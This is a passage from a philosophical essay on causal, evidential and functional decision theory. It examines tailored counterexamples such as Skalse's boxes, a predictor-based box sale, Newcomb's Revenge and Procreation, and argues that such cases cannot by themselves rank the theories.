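Someone replied with the ten-box problem from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, in which the target wins at most 10% of the time even if it randomizes. Christiano answered that the target still meets his standard, because if someone tells the target which box the rival takes, it can take that box too and win. The rival does better because it has information that the target lacks, not because it is wiser.

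The same is true of Skalse's boxes if the predictor consulted XDT about the problem without the hint. An agent who then learns that a well-informed rival takes the opaque box can take it as well and get $2,000.

The same exchange included a harder case. It uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem, and the rival is a CDT agent, who always takes both. The predictor simulates a UDT agent who has been told that the CDT agent takes both. The chance that box B holds the million equals the chance that this simulated agent takes only box B. The real UDT agent is then given the same true hint and has to choose.

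If she copies the rival, so does the simulated agent, and she gets $1,000. If she takes only box B, she gets $1,000,000 and the rival gets $1,001,000. Randomizing doesn't help either. Let q be the probability that she takes only box B:

- She averages q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.
- The rival averages q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The rival is ahead by q × $1,000. She can close the gap only by lowering q to zero, which leaves them both with $1,000.

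She fails Christiano's standard even though she knows exactly what the rival does, because the predictor had already taken her response to that hint into account. A predictor can make the hint in Skalse's boxes useless in the same way, by checking what XDT permits an agent to do after hearing that the rival takes the opaque box. If XDT permits copying the rival, the box is empty.

By Christiano's standard, if the hint is enough to prevent a loss, the target lacked information or computing time, much as UDT lacked axioms before Fallenstein's optimality theorem supplied them. If the hint doesn't help, more thinking wouldn't have helped either, but that doesn't make the loss a mistake. In the Newcomb case, taking one box earns the UDT agent $1,000,000, and any other answer from her procedure would have earned less.

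### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In all these examples, the target leaves with less than somebody else. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a problem with a worse result, in which an agent pays to play and loses money even though it could have declined. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this result, because a CDT agent that expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to take part, so it never expects to lose money.

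In their scenario, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. He has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

A CDT buyer reasons about what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted box 1, and the same goes for box 2:

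- Probability that box 1 holds $3: p₀ + p₂
- Probability that box 2 holds $3: p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. He therefore expects a net gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and buys it.

But whichever box he buys, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. He gets $3 a quarter of the time, so his average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT buyer works this out beforehand and buys nothing.

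The buyer loses 25 cents on average, which is 25 cents worse than all four benchmarks: the best any predictable agent could do, what an EDT rival gets, what he would have got if his procedure had output "buy nothing", and what he would have got by walking away. The predictor anticipates the player's choice, as in Death in Damascus, but the player here can buy nothing, which the predictor can't punish.

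Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in a note why this is worse than the losses that every theory suffers. Anyone can make a theory look bad by rewarding people for using a different one, but this gives no general way to make an agent lose money *voluntarily*, when it could walk away at no cost. They add that a causal theorist may dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody is likely to meet it, whereas a seller who can profit from CDT agents has an incentive to seek them out.

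Adding an entry fee to Skalse's boxes shows the difference. Suppose taking either box costs $1,200, and the predictor consults the target about this version. An EDT or FDT agent sees that she would lose $200 on the transparent box and $1,200 on an empty opaque one, so she declines. A CDT agent who is 70% sure that the opaque box holds $2,000 values it at $1,400, pays the fee and gets nothing, but one who is only 30% sure declines. With the seller's second box, the CDT agent buys whatever his prior is, because any doubt that one box holds money makes him more confident that the other does.

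The seller can profit with any accuracy above chance, not just 75%, if she adjusts the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could offer $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents from buying one of the boxes, but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

Human beings are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Christiano turned the sale into a bet on that game. Someone offers a player $6 if she wins and takes $5 if she loses. In her experience she wins 30% of the time and loses 40%, so she averages −$0.20 a round. Whatever move the opponent is about to make, one of her moves would gain $6, one would lose $5 and one would tie. Under CDT, the expected values of her three moves therefore always add up to $1, so at least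 one of them is worth 33 cents or more, and she plays even though she could refuse.

A second version of the sale turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. A CDT buyer treats his own choice on Tuesday like any other future event, so he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, and he pays the 20 cents. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. An EDT agent who knew he would be following CDT by Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so Oesterheld and Conitzer blame the purchase rather than the Monday decision.

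### What causal theorists reply

If the buyer tossed a coin and the seller couldn't predict the result, he would find the money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a buyer following ordinary CDT always considers at least one box as good as the coin. At most he is indifferent, and he may then break the tie alphabetically, which the seller can predict. Adding a cent to one box can remove the indifference. The seller might also empty both boxes if she sees him using a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* a loss, so a CDT buyer would go back to picking a box.

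In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack, which evaluates the boxes by what the buyer believed before deliberating. Schwarz thinks an option is acceptable only if it still looks best when the buyer chooses it, and here no option does. Once he settles on box 1, box 2 looks better, and once he settles on buying nothing, buying looks better because both boxes probably hold $3. He should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT buyer and has no reason to pay on Monday.

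If the seller can foresee it, no state of mind is stable. Schwarz is less sure what to say here, and in *Decision problems without equilibria* he says he is unsure about such cases generally. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He suggests that buying nothing may be better for some further reason, or that rationality may give no verdict. If there is no verdict, someone who expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday has a good reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. Schwarz doubts that this would be very bad, since CDT would not have licensed the purchase. On this reply, CDT does not recommend the loss, but it also gives a predictable program no recommendation.

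Solomon suggests that a causal theorist can also appeal to risk aversion, in discussing a similar problem called the Frustrater. An agent may take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take one box, all the money is in the other, and if it expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Ordinary CDT always values at least one box at $50 or more, so it never recommends the envelope. Solomon applies a rule from Lara Buchak, under which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and gives less than full weight to the chance of doing better. Suppose the weight is the square of that chance, and the agent thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% likely for each box. She then values each box at $31.25, so she takes the envelope.

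The same weighting gives mixed results in the two-box sale. If p is the probability that a box holds $3, buying it is worth −$1 + p² × $3. At p = 0.5 this is −$0.25, so a cautious buyer declines. But as he becomes surer that he will decline, he should become more confident that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes. Once p passes about 0.58, buying looks worthwhile again. Solomon accepts this limit in the Frustrater, where risk aversion permits choosing the envelope but doesn't always require it.

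Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two repairs of their own. In one, the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have favoured before his first decision. He then refuses the Monday offer, but if the sale is the only decision, he still buys a box. The repair also makes his later choices depend, oddly, on whether he made a trivial one earlier. If he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint and a predictor scans him on Friday, he takes one box in Newcomb's problem on Saturday, but without the Thursday choice he takes both.

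The other repair lets the buyer hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the one under which it does worst. Under one distribution box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 probably is, so both boxes look bad and he keeps his dollar. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every distribution. This keeps the part of CDT that most causal theorists care about, though it gives up the idea that a rational agent has a single probability for each event.

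A causal theorist could instead defend the purchase by saying, as she does about Newcomb's problem, that the seller gives better opportunities to people who don't use CDT. If the seller's errors are evenly spread, each box holds $3 with probability 0.875 for someone who buys nothing, so that person passes up an average gain of about $1.63. The CDT buyer at least tries to get whatever money is there. But he can't hold this view for long, because once he has paid his dollar, he treats his choice as evidence about the prediction and agrees with the seller that his box is worth 75 cents, as he knew he would before he paid.

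## Why tailored counterexamples cannot rank causal, evidential and functional decision theory

The description of Skalse's boxes names a decision theory, and a critic can insert whichever one she wants to attack. A defender of CDT can insert "FDT" and point out that FDT agents leave $2,000 in the opaque box, and a defender of FDT can respond by inserting "CDT". The seller who profits from CDT buyers doesn't have to mention CDT, because she predicts what each buyer will do. An EDT buyer who hears the same offer keeps his dollar.

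Neither of them has given a reason to prefer one theory to the other. The argument for this has two premises:

1. For any theory that someone has made definite enough to run, the recipe produces a problem in which an agent who follows it does worse than some rival.
2. In a problem built by the recipe, replacing the named theory with another one gives a problem that the other theory loses.

A critic who knows that an environment can simulate an agent and punish whatever it chooses expects CDT, EDT and FDT each to have a losing problem before she examines any of them. She therefore learns nothing about how FDT compares with the other two by finding a problem where it loses. This argument covers only the existence of such a problem, so how a theory loses, or by how much, might still be informative.

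### Whether every theory can be a target

Some critics doubt that anyone can make FDT definite enough to run. FDT requires an agent to ask what would follow if a program returned an output that it doesn't return. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that there are no facts about what would follow, so nobody can adequately formalize the theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* raises the worry that in mathematics everything follows from a false assumption. Suppose FDT in fact recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The assumption that it recommends taking both then implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it holds a million dollars.

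If jessicata is right, nobody can use the recipe against FDT, because a predictor would have no FDT program to run. This hardly counts in FDT's favour, since nobody could follow FDT either. Someone who liked the theory would have to use a program based on it instead, and the recipe would produce a problem on which that program loses.

People who accept FDT's reasoning also have to add details before a predictor can run it. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops 2026) describes 1,000 agents who run the same deterministic program but have different serial numbers, which they know. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, while volunteers get nothing back. CDT and EDT agents never volunteer, so they get nothing. The best plan is for exactly one agent to volunteer, which is worth about $999,000 to each agent before she learns her number.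 But there are 1,000 such plans, one for each serial number, and loops notes that the original paper on FDT gives no rule for choosing between them. A program that makes agent 1 volunteer and a program that makes agent 1,000 volunteer would both follow FDT, at least in the version that chooses whole plans, so a predictor who wants to punish agent 1's choice needs to know which program she runs.

### Three targets and three players

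Suppose CDT, EDT and FDT each have a definite program, and each takes a turn as the theory named in Skalse's boxes and as the theory the player follows. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $2,000 unless the named theory permits taking it. When the named theory isn't the player's own, assume she has worked out what it recommends and sees no link between her choice and that recommendation.

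| Theory the predictor consults | CDT player gets | EDT player gets | FDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | no stable verdict ($1,000 or $0) | $2,000 or $1,000 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
| EDT | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| FDT | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

When EDT or FDT is the target, it permits only the transparent box, so the target gets $1,000 and the other two players take the $2,000.

CDT has no stable verdict on its own version of the problem. An agent who knows what CDT permits can check each possibility:

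- If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000, so she should take the opaque one.
- If CDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty, so she should take the transparent one.
- If CDT permits either box, the opaque box is again empty, so she should take only the transparent one.

An agent who knows which choice CDT is supposed to permit, and who reasons causally, reaches a different answer. A CDT program must still return an answer, which depends on its prior and on when it stops deliberating. In the table's first row, the first figure applies if the program takes the transparent box, and the rivals then get $2,000. The second applies if it takes the opaque box, which is then empty, so the program gets nothing and the rivals get $1,000.

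Naming CDT in the problem affects only how much the other agents can win. The same trouble arises for CDT when the description names no theory and the predictor predicts whoever is choosing. Whichever option a CDT agent leans towards, it then has reason to prefer another, as in Death in Damascus, while EDT and FDT agents take the transparent box and get $1,000. Anyone who thinks this instability discredits CDT can argue from this version, and causal theorists will answer as they do about Death in Damascus.

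If the predictor consults each theory equally often, the players' totals are equal. Over the three games, each player collects $5,000 if the CDT program takes the transparent box and $4,000 if it takes the opaque box. The totals are still equal in the second case because each rival loses as much from the empty box as the CDT player does.

The assumption that players see no link between different theories matters more for some players than for others. EDT and FDT often agree, so an EDT player who hasn't worked out what FDT recommends might treat her own choice as evidence about it. If she assigns probability c to the opaque box being empty given that she takes it, she values it at $2,000 × (1 − c). She takes the transparent box whenever c is above 0.5, and misses the $2,000. Once she works out what FDT recommends, her choice is no longer evidence about it. An FDT player facing a predictor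 that consults EDT may still see a link after working out EDT's answer, because under FDT one output can depend on another even when the agent already knows both. A CDT player doesn't have this problem, since she treats the contents as fixed and only needs to know what they are.

### The matched comparison

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which the player has to act differently from a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and call it unfair to her. To compare Fiona with Carl, their CDT agent, they propose testing how each does when required to act differently from their own copy. If both agents are deterministic, each acts as their copy does, so both lose and the comparison favours neither.

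A matched comparison uses only the three cells in the table where a theory faces the environment tailored to it. EDT and FDT each get $1,000, and CDT gets either $1,000 or nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that they don't know a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the analogous problem for another, or whether an analogue always exists. The copy game is easy to translate because the theory appears in only one place and the rule treats every copy alike. Skalse's boxes are also easy to translate. Other problems are harder for at least three reasons.

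Changing the name may remove the loss. In Problem 1 from 2012, TDT agents end up $1,000 behind CDT agents. But if the predictor simulates a CDT agent instead of a TDT agent, CDT does no worse than any rival. To recreate the loss, someone would have to change the payoffs as well, and it isn't obvious which version deserves to be called the analogue. (The second premise of the name-swapping argument avoids this difficulty because it covers only problems built by the recipe, which sets the payoffs after checking what the target does.)

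A problem can also target a feature that only some theories have. FDT and CDT agents both use a graph of what depends on what, but an EDT agent doesn't. If someone fined agents for drawing a certain arrow in their graph, EDT agents would face no corresponding fine.

Finally, a translator has to choose a prior and a tie-breaking rule for the new target. In Skalse's boxes, this choice makes little difference for an EDT or FDT target, but it can cost a CDT target $1,000.

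The matched comparison is also less neutral than it looks. If each agent faces the version of Problem 1 that simulates it, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000, so the TDT agent is $999,000 ahead instead of $1,000 behind. They would get the same amounts in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because matching the problems means that each agent faces a predictor that has run that agent's decision procedure. A causal theorist who rejects Newcomb's problem as a test of rationality will reject the matched comparison for the same reason.

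### Whether Newcomb's problem targets CDT

Causal theorists can turn the name-swapping argument against their critics by saying that Newcomb's problem is tailored to make CDT lose. Gibbard and Harper, and David Lewis, held that its predictor rewards people for being irrational. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which criticizes this view, describes it as the dominant one in decision theory. If this view is right, CDT's failure to get the million is no stronger evidence against it than failing to get $2,000 is against FDT.

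Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the complaint with a theory that tells agents to choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but does well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it. Nobody would adopt the theory for that reason, and causal theorists think Newcomb's problem favours EDT and FDT in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we know the alphabetical rule is bad because it fails almost everywhere else. They say much the same of EDT, which they think the smoking lesion problem discredits. But the two sides disagree about whether FDT is rational, so a causal theorist can't explain away its success by assuming it is irrational.

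Their reply that the predictor punishes two-boxing, not a theory, has some support, since followers of the same theory can get different amounts. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed versions of evidential reasoning that recommend smoking in the lesion case and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so their followers get $1,000, as CDT agents do. But a CDT agent can get the million if someone offers her a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction. She accepts because the commitment causes the box to be full. She refuses a similar commitment not to smoke because it wouldn't affect whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this difference that the two cases aren't alike.

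Newcomb's problem doesn't name a decision theory, so it has no name to swap for another, but the payoffs in Skalse's problem also depend only on what people do. The more important difference is that CDT agents would get the million if CDT recommended taking one box, whereas XDT agents in Skalse's problem would find the opaque box empty if XDT recommended taking it. Causal theorists accept both claims but deny that what agents would have gained by being different people determines what is rational for someone already facing the boxes.

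They also agree with Joyce that one-boxers had better options. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among people whose boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, calls this the simplest argument for taking both boxes. But the average one-boxer gets $979,000 more than the average two-boxer, because nearly all the full boxes go to one-boxers.

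*On Functional Decision Theory* makes the same comparison when both boxes are transparent. A person does better by taking both boxes, whether they see the million or an empty box. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents do better on average if one also counts how often each kind of agent finds a full box. In a reply to a commenter, he says he would rather judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He thinks this test is somewhat better but admits he can't prove it.

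The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a recent defence of FDT. One commenter called Newcomb's problem unfair because it punishes people for picking the most useful option in their situation, and added that every theory maximizes expected utility by its own definition, so every theory is best by its own standard. Someone replied that people at least agree about outcomes, since they all prefer more money and don't want to die in a desert. This agreement doesn't settle the matter, because the table of one-boxers and two-boxers contains only sums of money and the two sides still disagree about which sums to compare.

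Newcomb's problem is therefore not a tailored counterexample in the way Skalse's boxes are. The name-swapping argument leaves open whether Newcomb's problem counts against CDT.

### Procreation

If Newcomb's problem favours FDT, a causal theorist might look for a problem that favours CDT. *On Functional Decision Theory* contains one, called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows doing so would make his life miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather have a miserable life than none. So FDT recommends having a child. A CDT agent in his position treats his own existence as settled, so he has no child and is much happier.

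Some illustrative numbers make the comparison clearer. Let a good life be worth 10, a miserable one 4 and never existing 0. Suppose that a father always has a child if his theory recommends it, and has one by accident 10% of the time if it doesn't. An FDT son compares a certain 4 with a 10% chance of 10, which is worth 1, so he has a child. Suppose also that a CDT father has no reason to want one, and that an FDT son sees no link between his own choice and a CDT father's. The sons then average the following, counting those who never exist:

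| | FDT son | CDT son |
|---|---|---|
| Father follows FDT | 4 | 10 |
| Father follows CDT | 1 | 1 |

Schwarz's case is the row with the FDT father, where the CDT son ends up 6 ahead. It has the same structure as Problem 1 from 2012. The FDT father makes a sacrifice that benefits his son, just as the simulated TDT agent leaves $1,000 behind so that box B will be full. A CDT son gets the benefit without making the sacrifice himself. If the father follows CDT, he makes no such sacrifice, and the two sons do equally well.

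In January 2019 a commenter called artifax criticized the case by assuming that father and son follow the same theory. If the father faced exactly the same choice, his own father must have followed FDT too, and so on back through the family. But the chain must start with someone who had no such reason to have a child. He would have chosen a happier life without one, and none of his descendants would exist. artifax concluded that if every prediction is certain, no FDT agent can face the problem. If the link between father and son is only probable, following FDT makes a son more likely to exist, so FDT does better.

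With the numbers above, FDT averages 4 and CDT averages 1 if father and son follow the same theory. Schwarz replied that he had meant a case with uncertainty, so nothing in it is impossible. He added that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

Schwarz's reply works if one compares only sons who exist. A CDT son then has a life worth 10, and an FDT son who sees himself as linked to his father has a life worth 4, whoever their fathers were. artifax's comparison also counts the sons who never exist. Schwarz's description supports assigning a value to nonexistence, because the man in the story prefers a miserable life to none, but a causal theorist can reply that no one who has to choose faces nonexistence as an alternative. The same argument arises over Newcomb's problem, with a full box in place of existence. The Procreation problem can't settle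 it, and Schwarz's version makes FDT look worse partly because it fixes the father's theory as FDT while letting the son's theory vary.

### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* responds to a case raised by a critic, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. In this case, which the post calls Newcomb's Revenge, the mind reader from the discussion of fairness fills the opaque box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent's choice in front of the mind reader does not affect the contents, so CDT and FDT agents both take both boxes. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000.

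According to the post, the FDT agent loses only if the mind reader deceives the simulated copy of her into believing it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the copy knew that its answer to Newcomb's problem would decide whether the box in Revenge is full, it would take both boxes, because taking one would cost the real agent $1,000,000. The real agent would then get $1,001,000.

Deception can also favour FDT. In the mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, a different mind reader fills the box for anyone who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, so the FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. The post similarly argues that for every $1,000,000 bonus for running CDT, one can imagine an equal bonus for running FDT.

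The post proposes giving each problem a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and comparing the weighted totals.

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Bonus for CDT agents | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
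| Bonus for FDT agents | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Revenge and Apology cancel each other out, and so do the two bonuses. This leaves Newcomb's problem, where FDT is ahead. The post concludes that we can ignore problems that involve deception or reward an agent for running a particular theory, and that FDT wins.

The arithmetic is correct only if the two problems in each pair have equal weights. Suppose Newcomb's problem has a weight of 10%, Revenge 50%, Apology 40% and the bonuses 0%. The FDT agent then averages $500,900 and the CDT agent $501,000. More generally, if the bonuses cancel, the CDT agent averages more whenever the weight of Revenge exceeds that of Apology by more than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem.

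One argument for weighting Revenge and Apology equally is that they are equally simple, since their descriptions differ only in whether the mind reader rewards taking one box or both. This is reasonable if the weights measure simplicity. It is much weaker if they measure how often agents will face each problem, because equally simple problems need not be equally common. The descriptions "left-handed people" and "right-handed people" also differ by only one word, but far more people are right-handed.

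In Skalse's boxes, players average less the more often the predictor targets their theory. Suppose the CDT program takes the transparent box when it is the target. If the predictor targets a player's theory in a fraction w of games, that player averages $2,000 − $1,000 × w. If it targets FDT half the time and the other two theories a quarter of the time each, the FDT player averages $1,500 and the others average $1,750. A predictor might well target the most widely used theory, if only because its code is easiest to obtain, and this would put whichever theory had been most successful at a disadvantage.

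*On Functional Decision Theory* draws a similar conclusion about an engineer who wants to build the agent that will do best over its lifetime. She shouldn't build an FDT agent if someone intends to punish FDT agents. Schwarz adds that the ranking depends on what agents care about. In his example, two clones get five years each if both confess to a crime and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Selfish CDT agents both confess. But if a CDT agent minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her. Two such agents would do as well as two selfish FDT agents.

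A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* dismisses odd problems on the grounds that a theory of always jumping off the nearest cliff will win in some narrow circumstances but not on average. Few people would dispute that, but comparing CDT and FDT by their average performance requires weighting the decision problems, and nobody has agreed on the weights.

The weights can also change what an FDT agent does. In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, its author gives an example with a small Newcomb's problem involving $1 and $1,000, and a version of Revenge involving $1,000,000 and $1,000,000,000. Suppose an FDT agent thinks she is in the small problem but might be the copy inside Revenge. If she takes one box, she gains $999 in the small problem but costs the real agent a billion dollars in Revenge. She should take both boxes unless the chance that she is in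 Revenge is below about one in a million. The author therefore holds that FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on which other problems might occur and how likely they are.

Another commenter argued that the post's assumptions also remove FDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem. The post requires that the simulated copy and the real agent have the same information, so neither can tell which she is. Suppose a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be either, and cares how much the real agent gets. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the real agent to find $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box gains $499,500 on average, so she takes one box and does as well as an FDT agent. The post's ranking therefore also holds only if the CDT agent is sure she isn't the simulation or doesn't care what happens to the real agent.

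### What a separating case needs

To rank two decision theories, a problem should meet two conditions. The losing theory's followers should still lose when the predictor simulates whoever is choosing, rather than an agent that follows a named theory, and they should have been able to do better by choosing differently. Newcomb's problem meets both conditions by FDT's standards but fails the second by CDT's, because a causal theorist denies that taking one box would have earned anyone in her situation more money.

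Parfit's hitchhiker has the same weakness. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. In *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, the FDT agent pays and survives, while CDT and EDT agents would refuse to pay in town, so the driver leaves them behind. The case doesn't target any particular theory, but a causal theorist can still reply that someone already in town gains nothing by paying, however useful it was to be the sort of person who pays. A commenter doubts that FDT recommends paying a human driver, because the driver judges the traveller by things like her facial expression and doesn't run her algorithm. The critic therefore has to specify how the driver predicts her choice before counting the case in FDT's favour.

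Problems without a predictor lead to similar disputes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion against EDT, but *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that such a case would have to be highly unusual. Schwarz knows of no case where he thinks CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict, and he suspects Ahmed would say the same of EDT. If a theory's defenders accept its verdict in every case, another example in which they get less money won't persuade them unless they also think the choice was a mistake.

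The two-box sale comes closer to meeting this demand, because as soon as the CDT buyer has paid, he agrees that he paid too much. But some causal theorists deny that CDT implies that he should buy.
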